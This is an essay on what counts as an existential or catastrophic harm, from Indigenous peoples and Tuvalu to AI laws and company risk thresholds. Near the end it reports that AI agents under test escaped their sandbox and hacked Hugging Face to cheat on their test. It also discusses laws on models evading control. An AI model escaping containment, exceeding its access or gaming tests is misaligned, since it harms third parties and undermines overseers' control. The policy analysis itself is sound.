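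International law better supports the claim that the existence of peoples matters. In 1946 the UN General Assembly declared that genocide denies whole groups the right to exist, just as homicide denies individuals the right to live. The Genocide Convention of 1948 protects national, ethnic, racial and religious groups "as such", so destroying a group is a different crime from murdering the same number of people. But the governments that negotiated the convention removed a proposed ban on cultural genocide, the destruction of a group's language and institutions without killing its members. The UN's 2007 declaration on Indigenous peoples, which is not binding, gives them a right not to suffer forced assimilation or the destruction of their culture.

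The end of a people or state is not always bad, however. The Nazi state ceased to exist in 1945, and hardly anyone regrets it. If the members of a small people freely marry into a neighbouring one over several generations and take up its language, their people may end without anyone suffering. The argument's conclusion therefore holds only if the people or state was worth keeping or its end harmed someone. The philosopher Will Kymlicka offers one reason to think peoples are usually worth keeping. He argues that a culture gives its members the options that make their choices meaningful, so losing it harms them even if they keep their lives and property.

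### Living after the end of a world

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi scholar whose people's homelands are around the Great Lakes of North America, points out that many Indigenous peoples have already lived through what others dread most about a climate crisis. Under colonial rule, they have faced disasters including collapsing ecosystems, economic ruin, forced relocation and the breakdown of their cultures. Novels and films about climate change usually set the disaster in the future, and Whyte objects in *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* (2018) that this leaves these peoples out.

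In the nineteenth century, for example, the United States moved many Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma. The climate there was different, and they lost contact with most of the plants and animals they had lived with. Whyte quotes Robin Kimmerer, who regards today's climate crisis as déjà vu because it "once again" forces people to adapt to a new climate. Whyte and Preston Hardison, a policy analyst for the Tulalip Tribes, have often discussed how, for a people, losing access to an important species can be much the same as the species dying out. Hardison is asking about a people's relationship with the species, which can be lost even when a biologist would say the species survives elsewhere.

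Whyte also said, on the podcast For The Wild, that his ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia as extreme as those in many Hollywood films. The Anishinaabe, a group of peoples that includes the Potawatomi, used to govern themselves by a seasonal round, in which different institutions held authority at different times of the year as the ecosystems around them changed. American settlers set out to end this system. Most US citizens have now never heard of the Anishinaabe, who have worse health and less wealth than their neighbours and little power to protect their environment.

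The ancestors' likely reaction is a weak test by itself, since a medieval farmer might be horrified by any modern city, even one whose residents are content. Whyte's better evidence is "dramatically curtailed collective agency", the loss of a people's power to direct its own affairs. Sienicki and Sienicki would call this loss existential if it happened permanently to all of humanity, even if people went on living comfortably. It seems to be the same kind of loss when it happens to one people, though much smaller.

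In *Is There Any World to Come?*, the philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro (2015) distinguish a "world without us", which human extinction would leave, from an "us without world", in which people survive but the world they belonged to does not. In *The end of a world is not the end of all*, an interview with the philosopher Andrea Cavalletti, they say that the Indigenous peoples of the Americas know how to live in a world ravaged by "an enemy civilization". They say this example might inspire others, because they think the civilisation that did the damage is now becoming its own enemy.

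None of these writers claims that the peoples themselves came to an end. Whyte quotes Larry Gross's statement that "Indians survived the apocalypse", and Cavalletti notes that there are more Indigenous people in the Amazon region now than there were eighty years ago. If what happened to them was existential, it was more like the collapse or permanent dystopia that Bostrom and Ord describe than like extinction. But to say that these peoples have permanently lost most of their future would repeat the mistake of nineteenth-century officials, who called Native Americans a vanishing race, which made it easier to take their land. Whyte writes largely about the future these peoples are working towards. Colonisation killed perhaps nine tenths of the population of the Americas, so it was certainly a catastrophe. The term "existential catastrophe" fits the peoples that disappeared altogether, and it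 may also fit the ways of life that the survivors lost.

### The Crow after the buffalo

*Radical Hope* (2006), by the American philosopher Jonathan Lear, is the most detailed account of how a way of life can end. It describes the Crow, a people of the northern Great Plains who lived by hunting buffalo and fighting their neighbours, above all the Sioux. By the mid-1880s the buffalo were almost gone, the US government had forbidden war between tribes, and the Crow were living on a reservation. Their chief, Plenty Coups, told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman in the 1920s, but did not want to talk about the reservation years. He said that when the buffalo went away, his people's hearts fell to the ground, and "after this nothing happened."

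Plenty Coups was not speaking literally, since he farmed, travelled to Washington to defend Crow land, and took part in the burial of the Unknown Soldier in 1921. Lear suggests he may have meant that the things that used to count as events in a Crow life could no longer happen. A Crow warrior won honour by counting coups, which included striking an armed enemy with a coup-stick before harming him. He could also plant the stick in the ground during a battle to show that he would not retreat past it. Once there were no more battles, pushing a stick into the ground no longer counted as planting a coup-stick, just as dropping a slip of paper into a box is not voting in a country without elections.

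This is a deeper loss than defeat in battle, because a defeated warrior still knows what victory would have been. Nearly everything the Crow did had been connected with hunting and war, even cooking a meal, which gave the men strength to fight. When hunting and war ended, the Crow lost their standards for a good life as well as the means of living one. A Crow woman, Pretty Shield, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand. Kymlicka's argument fits this case well, because the people who lost their culture were still alive to suffer from the loss.

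The evidence is thin, because Lear builds much of his account on a remark that Plenty Coups made in old age through an interpreter. Lear says he is exploring what Plenty Coups might have meant, and his interpretation could be wrong about the man and still describe a real kind of loss. That loss also doesn't imply that the Crow came to an end as a people. Plenty Coups had believed since a childhood dream that they could survive if they listened and learned as the chickadee does, although he could not have said what a good Crow life would be like afterwards. Lear calls this "radical hope". The Crow Nation now has more than ten thousand members and still holds part of its old territory. Its nineteenth-century way of life ended for good, but the people survived, so whether the Crow suffered an existential catastrophe depends on whether the question is about the way of life or the people.

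### Nations that could lose their land

Four states consist entirely or almost entirely of atolls, low rings of coral that mostly rise only a few metres above the sea: Tuvalu, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands and the Maldives. Together they have about 700,000 people, fewer than one in 11,000 of the world's population. Tuvalu has only about 10,000. A wave that killed Tuvalu's entire population would kill one person in 820,000 worldwide, far too few for a global catastrophe.

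A wave that kills the 10,000 people living in Tuvalu is worse than one that kills 10,000 people in China, though someone who counts only deaths will find them equally bad. China would still have its language, laws and institutions afterwards, while only the several thousand Tuvaluans who live abroad could preserve anything of Tuvalu's.

Tuvaluans mainly fear rising seas, however, which are more likely than a single wave to make the islands unlivable. This would take decades and may happen without the land disappearing. Paul Kench and colleagues found in 2018 that Tuvalu's land area had grown by about 3 percent in four decades, because waves pile up sand and broken coral on the shores. More frequent floods and salt in the groundwater could still force people to leave.

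Climate scientists have been slow to say when a threat like this becomes existential. Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022), in *The existential risk space of climate change*, call a risk existential if it threatens the existence of a person, a community, a nation state or humanity. This includes threats to survival and to basic needs such as water, food, health and shelter, but usually not threats to well-being.

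They see scale as a main source of ambiguity in the debate, and ask anyone who calls a risk existential to specify who is affected. By their definition, the 2021 floods in Germany were existential for many people and some small communities, but not for the country. They suggest that an existential risk to a nation might be high-level, and one to a few individuals low-level.

Huggel and colleagues' definition has two weaknesses. It does not require the harm to last, so a flood that leaves a family without shelter for a month seems to qualify, whereas Bostrom would call it endurable. Its levels of severity are also based on the needs of individuals, which can differ from those of a people. If every Tuvaluan moved to a comfortable house in Auckland or Brisbane, nobody's survival or basic needs would be in danger, yet Tuvalu might be coming to an end. Huggel and colleagues allow for exceptions,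 such as Indigenous people in the Andes who say their community would no longer exist if the glaciers were gone. It is odd to treat such cases as exceptions, because they are the best reason to speak of existential threats to groups at all.

The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, considered the future of island states in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. UNRIC's *Climate*, a UN information page, reports that the court's president, Judge Iwasawa Yuji, called climate change an "urgent and existential threat". He ended by describing the questions before the court as an existential problem on a planetary scale, according to IISD, an environmental research institute. The states that argued for the islands made a narrower claim, quoted by a commentator on the legal site Verfassungsblog, that rising seas threaten "the very statehood of small island States".

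Under the traditional test, a state needs a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to deal with other states. The court said briefly that once a state exists, losing one of these elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood". Another Verfassungsblog commentator regrets that the judges gave no reasons, but reads the sentence as general agreement with the UN's International Law Commission, which had declared in May 2025 that statehood should continue even if a state loses all its territory. A University of Auckland commentary calls the court "minimalist" on this point but describes the statement as significant. The opinion also mentions forced displacement and the effects of sea-level rise on territory, which Völkerrechtsblog's *The ICJ's Historic Nod to Self-Determination and Climate Change Impacts* (2025) connects with the right of peoples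 to govern themselves.

Continued statehood would be valuable to Tuvalu because, although its land covers only about 26 square kilometres, as a state it controls the fishing in some 750,000 square kilometres of ocean. Fishing licences bring in a large part of its government's revenue. Yet the court's statement protects the state and not the community. Tuvalu could keep its seat at the UN and its fishing income while its citizens were scattered across Australia and New Zealand and their grandchildren spoke only English. A people can also survive without a state. In 1945 the British colonial authorities moved most of the Banabans to Rabi Island in Fiji, after phosphate mining had ruined their home island. The Banabans had no state of their own, but their descendants on Rabi are still a distinct people.

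The Banabans moved together, whereas Erikson found that the community at Buffalo Creek had not survived the scattering of its members. Under a treaty that took effect in 2024, Australia offers visas to up to 280 Tuvaluans a year, chosen by a ballot that is not designed to keep neighbours together. Moving everyone at that rate would take more than 35 years. The treaty also recognises that Tuvalu will remain a state regardless of sea-level rise.

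### From peoples to persons

If a threat can be existential for a nation of 10,000, it is hard to say why it could not be existential for one person. Kamala Harris (2023) applied the word to individuals in *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a speech she gave in London the day before she attended the British government's summit on AI safety. She first discussed AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons, which people call existential because they could endanger humanity. She then described harms that are already happening and that "to many people, also feel existential".

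Harris gave four examples and asked whether each was not existential for those affected. A faulty algorithm removes an elderly man from his healthcare plan. An abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit fake photographs. Biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison, and Harris asked whether that was not existential for his family. A flood of AI-generated falsehoods leaves people unable to tell fact from fiction, and she asked the same about democracy. She concluded that AI safety must cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

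Harris said each time who was affected, so nobody could think she was comparing one man's health insurance with human extinction. But her repeated question obscures differences between the harms. Losing treatment for a serious illness can kill someone. A wrongful arrest can ruin a life or be over in days. Detroit police held Robert Williams, a father of two, for about 30 hours in 2020 after a false facial recognition match. That was a serious injustice, but Williams and his family survived it. Harris may have used the word "feel" in her speech to acknowledge that a harm can seem existential to people who survive it.

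Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, share Harris's concern but do not extend the word in this way. They adopt Bostrom and Cirkovic's definition of existential risk, which refers to intelligent life as a whole, and say that algorithmic bias, false statements by chatbots, the displacement of human artists, misinformation and loss of privacy are not existential risks. They still want people to take these harms seriously, especially when they affect already disadvantaged groups. Their examples include a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 suggested different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. They also point out that about 90 percent of people in Mozambique lack internet access, so the data AI systems learn from largely leave them out.

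Their approach shows that someone can care about a minority's treatment without calling it existential. They use the word more loosely for benefits, calling advances such as faster drug development "existential benefits" even though neither a new antibiotic nor a biased algorithm determines whether humanity survives.

Supporters of the wider use could accept that it covers any death. Huggel and colleagues do, since their subjects include individuals, and Bostrom's grid also has a row for personal harms. But if every death is an existential catastrophe for someone, the term means little more than "death".

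A better place to draw the line is the meaning of "catastrophe". A death is existential for the person who dies, but everybody dies, and "catastrophe" is supposed to set some outcomes apart from ordinary harm. Peoples have no natural lifespan, and some have lasted thousands of years, so when violence or flooding ends one, that end was not inevitable. This difference only explains why we need a special word for the end of a people when we already have one for the end of a person. It does not imply that a person matters less. The line is not perfectly sharp, because a clan of thirty who are the last speakers of a language are both a small group of individuals and a whole people.

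### The case against the wider use

Critics of the wider use of "existential" can accept everything said so far about the Crow and Tuvalu and still object to the word. Their main complaint is that the wider use makes a bad argument look like a good one. Bostrom argues that existential catastrophes deserve priority because they would destroy the entire future of humanity. That reason doesn't apply when someone calls losing a health plan existential for the patient, because the word now means something else. But since the word is the same, health plans can seem to deserve the same priority.

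The change of meaning would also make estimates of risk useless, because a single figure for "existential risk" would combine very different probabilities. Even the specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament mostly thought human extinction by 2100 unlikely, but at least one people is almost certain to lose its language and institutions by then, since linguists think a language dies every few months. A government could not work out the chance of either event from the combined figure.

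Applying "existential" to losses like the Crow's also makes irreversibility hard to see. When the Crow lost their way of life, they themselves survived, as did other people who could record what had happened, help or compensate them, and pass on what they had learned. Human extinction would leave nobody to do any of this, and a permanent world dictatorship would leave people but nobody outside it to help them. If "existential" covers all of these cases, we need another term for those in which no outside help is possible. "Extinction" is too narrow because it leaves out the dictatorship.

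Another reason for caution is that calling a threat existential is a way of asking for permission to break the rules. Buzan and his co-authors therefore generally preferred to keep issues within normal politics. Huggel and colleagues note that people used the claim that Covid-19 was an existential threat to justify extraordinary measures. Claims about the survival of a people can be used to justify far worse. Before and during the Rwandan genocide, extremist newspapers and radio stations told Hutu that the Tutsi were planning to enslave or exterminate them, and many of the killers thought they were defending their own people. A group's fear for its existence may be well founded or invented, and calling a threat "existential for us" doesn't show which.

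### Naming the referent

Writers can avoid the ambiguity by always naming what is threatened. "Sea-level rise is existential" is ambiguous, but "sea-level rise could end Tuvalu as a community living on its own islands" is not. Researchers who mean humanity can write "existential for humanity". Naming what is threatened makes the flaw in the argument about priority easy to see, because "existential for the patient" does not imply "existential for humanity". It also makes people specify which of several things they expect to end.

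| Event | The individuals | The people or culture | The state | Humanity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crow confinement to a reservation | Many survived, in poverty | The people survived; its way of life did not | Crow self-rule greatly reduced | Survived |
| Everyone leaves Tuvalu | Survive | Depends largely on whether they stay together | May continue in law | Survives |
| A man receives a wrongful life sentence | One life ruined | Survives | Survives | Survives |
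| A permanent world dictatorship takes over | Most may survive | Some may survive | Independent states end | Loses most of its future |

Supporters of the wider use can also say that it came first. Buzan and his co-authors wrote about existential threats to nations and states four years before Bostrom defined existential risk, and politicians had used the phrase that way even earlier. On this view, Bostrom gave an ordinary phrase a special meaning, so his followers can't accuse everyone else of misusing it. This seems fair for ordinary speech, but a newcomer to a field that has defined its terms still has to say when they are using one differently.

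The complaint about irreversibility is only partly right, because a people that has lost its last members or last speakers is gone as completely as an extinct species, and outside help cannot bring it back. This loss differs from the end of humanity in scale, and saying whose existence is threatened makes the scale clear. Critics of the wider use of "existential" also tend to overlook that it can describe the harm done by a policy that sacrifices a small people to make humanity safer. If the term covers only threats to all of humanity, that policy does no existential harm.

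Naming the referent does not establish whether a group's fears are justified, or settle how to weigh the end of one people against a small reduction in the risk to all peoples. Speakers may also call a risk existential for dramatic effect without naming the referent. Huggel and colleagues observe that the public often calls climate risks existential when scientists would call them only high or very high.

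### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Much of the pressure to call present harms existential comes from a fear that they will otherwise get no attention. Jecker and colleagues claim that the "headline-grabbing nature" of existential risk diverts people from immediate threats. They have reasons for suspicion, such as technology companies' financial interest in shaping debates about AI ethics, but little direct evidence that attention has been diverted. One of their own sources suggests the opposite. When the journal *Nature* polled 1,600 scientists in 2023, after months of headlines about extinction, most of the scientists' concerns were about immediate and near-term problems, such as biased results and easier fraud.

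In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from AI's immediate harms. In three online experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read news headlines about AI. Some headlines presented AI as a catastrophic danger to humanity, others dealt with its immediate effects on society, and others with its benefits. Participants then said how worried they were about various risks. If extinction talk were a distraction, participants who read the catastrophic headlines should have been less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

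The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but their concern about present harms stayed high. Overall, participants were much more worried about present harms than about existential ones. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes concludes that discussion of long-term risks "is not automatically occurring at the expense of" alertness to present problems, and Gilardi says the debate should not be "either-or".

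These experiments are good evidence against one version of the claim, that reading about extinction makes people care less about harms already under way. A blog post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, overstates the case by treating the whole idea of distraction as refuted. Participants saw a few headlines once and reported their feelings soon afterwards, which is very different from reading such headlines for years. A person can also worry about two things as easily as one, but a legislature has limited time for debate, and a foundation that gives a million dollars to research on extinction cannot give the same million to people harmed by faulty algorithms. To find out whether that kind of distraction happens, researchers would have to follow budgets, laws and news coverage over time.

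Talk of extinction may not help its own cause either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection between the end of humanity and their own lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the message is about closer harms, such as losing a job, damaged relationships or poor mental health. Several of them work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI, so they were looking for effective messages. Their results fit Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people were already more worried about present harms.

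None of these studies tested the effect of the word "existential". Nobody knows whether people would care more about a wrongful arrest, or about Tuvalu, if someone called it existential, or whether they would care less about the end of humanity after hearing the word used for both.

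## How AI laws and company policies define catastrophe

In several recent AI laws, the word "catastrophic" determines which dangers a company must assess and which accidents it must report, and a company that fails to do so risks a fine. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act sets no minimum death toll, but California and New York have set one for AI that is far lower than any threshold for a global catastrophe.

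### California's threshold

California's legislators first tried to define catastrophic harm from AI in SB 1047, a 2024 bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill's "critical harms" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack, or a series of them, on critical infrastructure, or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision. Other grave harms of comparable severity also counted. It set no number for "mass casualties". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

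Newsom signed a less strict law, SB 53, in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. SB 53 applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and they can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

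The text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to either of two results. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than a billion dollars of damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which the model does at least one of three things:

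1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out lawful activity of the federal government. It also leaves out risks from information that people could find in much the same form in a source other than an AI model of this kind.

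Deaths and serious injuries count together, so an attack that killed 30 people and badly injured 25 would meet the threshold. An accidental error by a model that was following instructions would not qualify. If a hospital's AI system miscalculated doses and killed 60 patients in one night, the number would be high enough, but the model would not have escaped anyone's control, and a human who made the same mistake without meaning harm would not have committed murder. An airliner crash caused by a faulty model would be excluded for the same reason, although aviation engineers would call it catastrophic.

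It is slightly unclear what "arising from a single incident" applies to in the definition. If it applies only to property damage, which is mentioned just before it, then 51 deaths in 51 incidents would count. But the three causes are tied to the same phrase, so they too would apply only to property damage, and any 51 deaths to which a model materially contributed would count, whatever the model had done. Legislators are very unlikely to have meant this, and a court would probably apply the phrase to deaths too.

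The financial test may be easier to meet than it appears. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee mentions an exemption for risks that would reduce the value of equity, but the enacted definition contains no such exemption and counts intangible property. If an AI-driven cyberattack reduced a trillion-dollar company's share price by slightly more than 0.1 percent, someone could argue that the loss was large enough.

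### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. Amendments in 2026 brought it close to SB 53, with the same threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured and nearly the same causes and exclusions. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes one difference. Under New York's law, a model evading control counts only if it does so in a way "that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". This phrase is circular because it is part of the definition of catastrophic risk, so regulators will have to decide what it adds. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

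Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the first American law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus among these laws, similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and international approaches, all of which centre on published safety plans. That consensus covers what companies should do but not what counts as a disaster, as the European rules show.

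### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "systemic risk" instead of "catastrophic risk" and sets no numerical threshold for harm. A systemic risk must come from the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models and have a significant impact on the EU's market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". The harm must also be able to spread at scale.

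A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation", the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do. They must also look for other risks, and the code's examples include risks to public mental health, economic security and democratic processes, and risks from concentrated power. Speed is one of several features the code lists as contributing to systemic risk, along with harm being hard to reverse or setting off further harms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed.

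The Act has a separate, much lower standard for a "serious incident", which a company must report. One death is enough if the AI directly or indirectly led to it. Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment also qualifies, as does a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code sets reporting deadlines from 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

### What the companies count

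AI companies have mostly set a much higher threshold than California. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a dangerous capability only if it meets several tests, including that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable". A slow harm can therefore qualify if it cannot be remedied, which is a better rule than requiring all harm to be sudden. In practice, though, the three capabilities OpenAI tracks concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI began rewriting its safety rules after its agents broke into another company in July 2026.

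Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used almost the same numbers and required that an AI model directly cause the devastation. The company has rewritten that policy several times. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, it also introduced a separate framework for complying with the law. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework refers to "severe" harm without giving a number. It covers weapons, cyberattacks, AI research, models that might undermine human control, and manipulation that changes people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

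| Text | Deaths or injuries | Money | Listed causes | Single incident | Rights or society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties" | $500 million | Weapons, cyberattacks, crimes by a model, comparable harms | No | No |
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Weapons, cyberattacks or crimes by a model, evading control | Yes | No |
| RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Yes | No |
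| EU AI Act and code | No number | No number | Four that companies must always assess; others possible | No | Yes |
| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, self-improvement | No, but instantaneous or irremediable | No |
| Anthropic (2023) | Thousands | Hundreds of billions | Direct cause must be an AI model | No | No |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Severe" | No number | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, AI research, loss of control | No | Partly, through manipulation |

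A nerve gas attack that killed 300 people would be a catastrophe under California's SB 53 but would fall below OpenAI's threshold for "severe harm". OpenAI must still treat the risk of such an attack as catastrophic in the plan that the law requires. Its own higher threshold matters only for decisions that the law leaves to the company, such as when to hold back a model.

### Four cases

If someone uses an AI model to plan an attack that kills 60 people in one afternoon, the attack meets SB 53's death threshold and its single-incident requirement. Whether it qualifies as a catastrophe then depends on the weapon. It qualifies if the model gave expert help in making nerve gas. If the model helped the attacker choose a street to drive a truck down, the attack does not qualify, because a truck is not on the law's list of weapons and a human did the killing. In the EU, nerve gas falls under one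 of the four risks that signatories must always assess. For the truck attack, the company would have to consider whether its model's advanced capabilities made such attacks easier on a large scale, which they probably did not. The company might still have to report the deaths as a serious incident.

In the second case, 60 users of a chatbot kill themselves over a year, each after long conversations in which it encouraged suicide. SB 53 excludes these deaths for two independent reasons. They come from many incidents, and California normally treats encouraging a suicide as a different crime from murder. Under the EU rules, each death could be a serious incident if investigators could show that the chatbot led to it. The pattern could also be a systemic risk, since it concerns public health and a popular model could repeat it in every country where people use it.

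Suppose AI steals $2,000 from each of a million people, or $2 billion in total. SB 53 covers theft, including theft by deception, if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A single AI agent that ran the whole fraud on its own would probably qualify, but the same losses would not if a thousand criminals each used the model to cheat a thousand people. The EU code's examples include risks to economic security, and the AI Act has no rule against adding small losses together. Under the EU rules, whether the fraud counted would depend more on how far it could spread than on who controlled it.

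The last case is the public slowly losing political influence, which Kulveit and colleagues describe as part of gradual disempowerment. SB 53 does not apply even if the loss becomes total and permanent, because nobody dies, no property is lost and no model disobeys. The EU text does cover effects on society as a whole, and the code mentions democratic processes and concentrated power. But each AI company assesses the risks from its own models. If the public loses influence because thousands of firms and ministries adopt dozens of models, every AI company could truthfully report that its contribution was small.

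Whether the chatbot deaths and the thefts count as catastrophes depends on the meaning of "incident", which SB 53 does not define. If all 60 suicides followed a faulty update that the company released on one day, a lawyer could argue that the release was a single incident. The company would answer that each conversation was a separate one. An autonomous fraud that took 2 billion dollars in one continuous operation would meet the financial threshold, but three separate frauds of about 670 million dollars each would not.

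Insurers have fought over a similar word. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center claimed that the two plane crashes were two "occurrences", which would have doubled an insurance limit of about 3.5 billion dollars. The courts found one occurrence for some insurers and two for others because their policies were worded differently. The two sides agreed on the facts and disputed only how to count them. A court applying SB 53 would have less wording to work with.

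### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. KTVU reports that they got onto the internet, used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw to enter Hugging Face's servers, and were looking for secret information that would help them cheat on the test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours, according to KQED.

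Nobody died, and nobody has reported losses near a billion dollars. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) noted that none of the recent incidents disclosed by AI companies had caused that much damage or widespread deaths. The intrusion was therefore not a catastrophe by California's numbers, but that does not quite settle whether OpenAI had to report it. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways:

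- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm
- developers lose control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Only the last could apply, because it requires no injury. It excludes deception during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking skills, so the exclusion clearly covers hacking inside the test. It less clearly covers an escape from the test, which OpenAI did not want. It is also debatable whether slipping past a technical barrier is "deceptive", and how much the episode shows about the risk of something worse.

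Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the state's emergency services office, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. LawAI, a legal research institute, says it "seems far from clear" whether the hack had to be reported under the laws of California, New York and Illinois. New York's law had not taken effect in July, so it could not have applied. Even if Snow is right, OpenAI may have had to include what it learned from the hack in its next summary of risks from internal use. SB 53 requires these summaries every three months unless the company sets another reasonable schedule.

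The gap was partly deliberate. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, amendments limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that actually cause harm. The vetoed SB 1047 would probably have covered the intrusion, because it required companies to report a model that acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been harmed yet. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener thinks choosing a narrower law was a mistake. The intrusion would have had a much better chance of qualifying in the EU, where the code requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

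OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants companies to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement would cover what happened to Hugging Face without lowering SB 53's threshold of 50 people, because it does not depend on how much harm results.

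### The AEGIS draft

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill, the AEGIS Act, that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than a billion dollars in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would need to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

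The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. It would leave state laws on child safety and civil rights in place, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

People who worry about AI risk were among the draft bill's harshest critics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected many of their objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that even after the threshold was met, officials would have to explain in detail why nothing short of blocking the model would work, and the judge would have to consider the harm to the developer. State courts might also lose their general power to stop a dangerous model. Calvin concluded that the public would be less protected than under existing law.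 Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable" overall, but objected that the government would not license the evaluators, who would then compete to offer companies the easiest checks. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, could not see how anyone who had watched the summer's events could still think a plan from June was enough.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied over the following days, and Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said the threshold came directly from California law and would not free companies from liability or limit the government's other ways of protecting the public. He accepted that it was probably time to look at the numbers again. He added that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse. Anthropic had some reason to worry about abuse,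 because in June the Trump administration had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Cimino was right about where the numbers came from, but the AEGIS draft uses them for a different purpose. California's threshold determines which risks a company must consider in advance and describe to the public. The draft's threshold determines when the government may step in, and the danger must also be imminent. Fifty deaths is a fairly low threshold for requiring a company to study a risk, but a high one when officials must prove the danger is about to happen, because by then there may be no time for a hearing.

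His point about other remedies is only partly convincing. People who suffered harm could still sue, which matters a great deal for the chatbot deaths and the thefts. But the claim that the government would keep its other tools is hard to reconcile with a clause that bars every other agency from suspending a model. Eight states were already asking a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards, and the draft might have ended such cases.

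Mowshowitz objected that the threshold would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which any reasonable person would agree a company should report. This is a fair criticism of the blocking power but less fair of the reporting rules, because Cimino said the draft would make companies report a model that broke out of containment and gained access to outside systems, however little harm resulted.

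### Rival bills and the months since October

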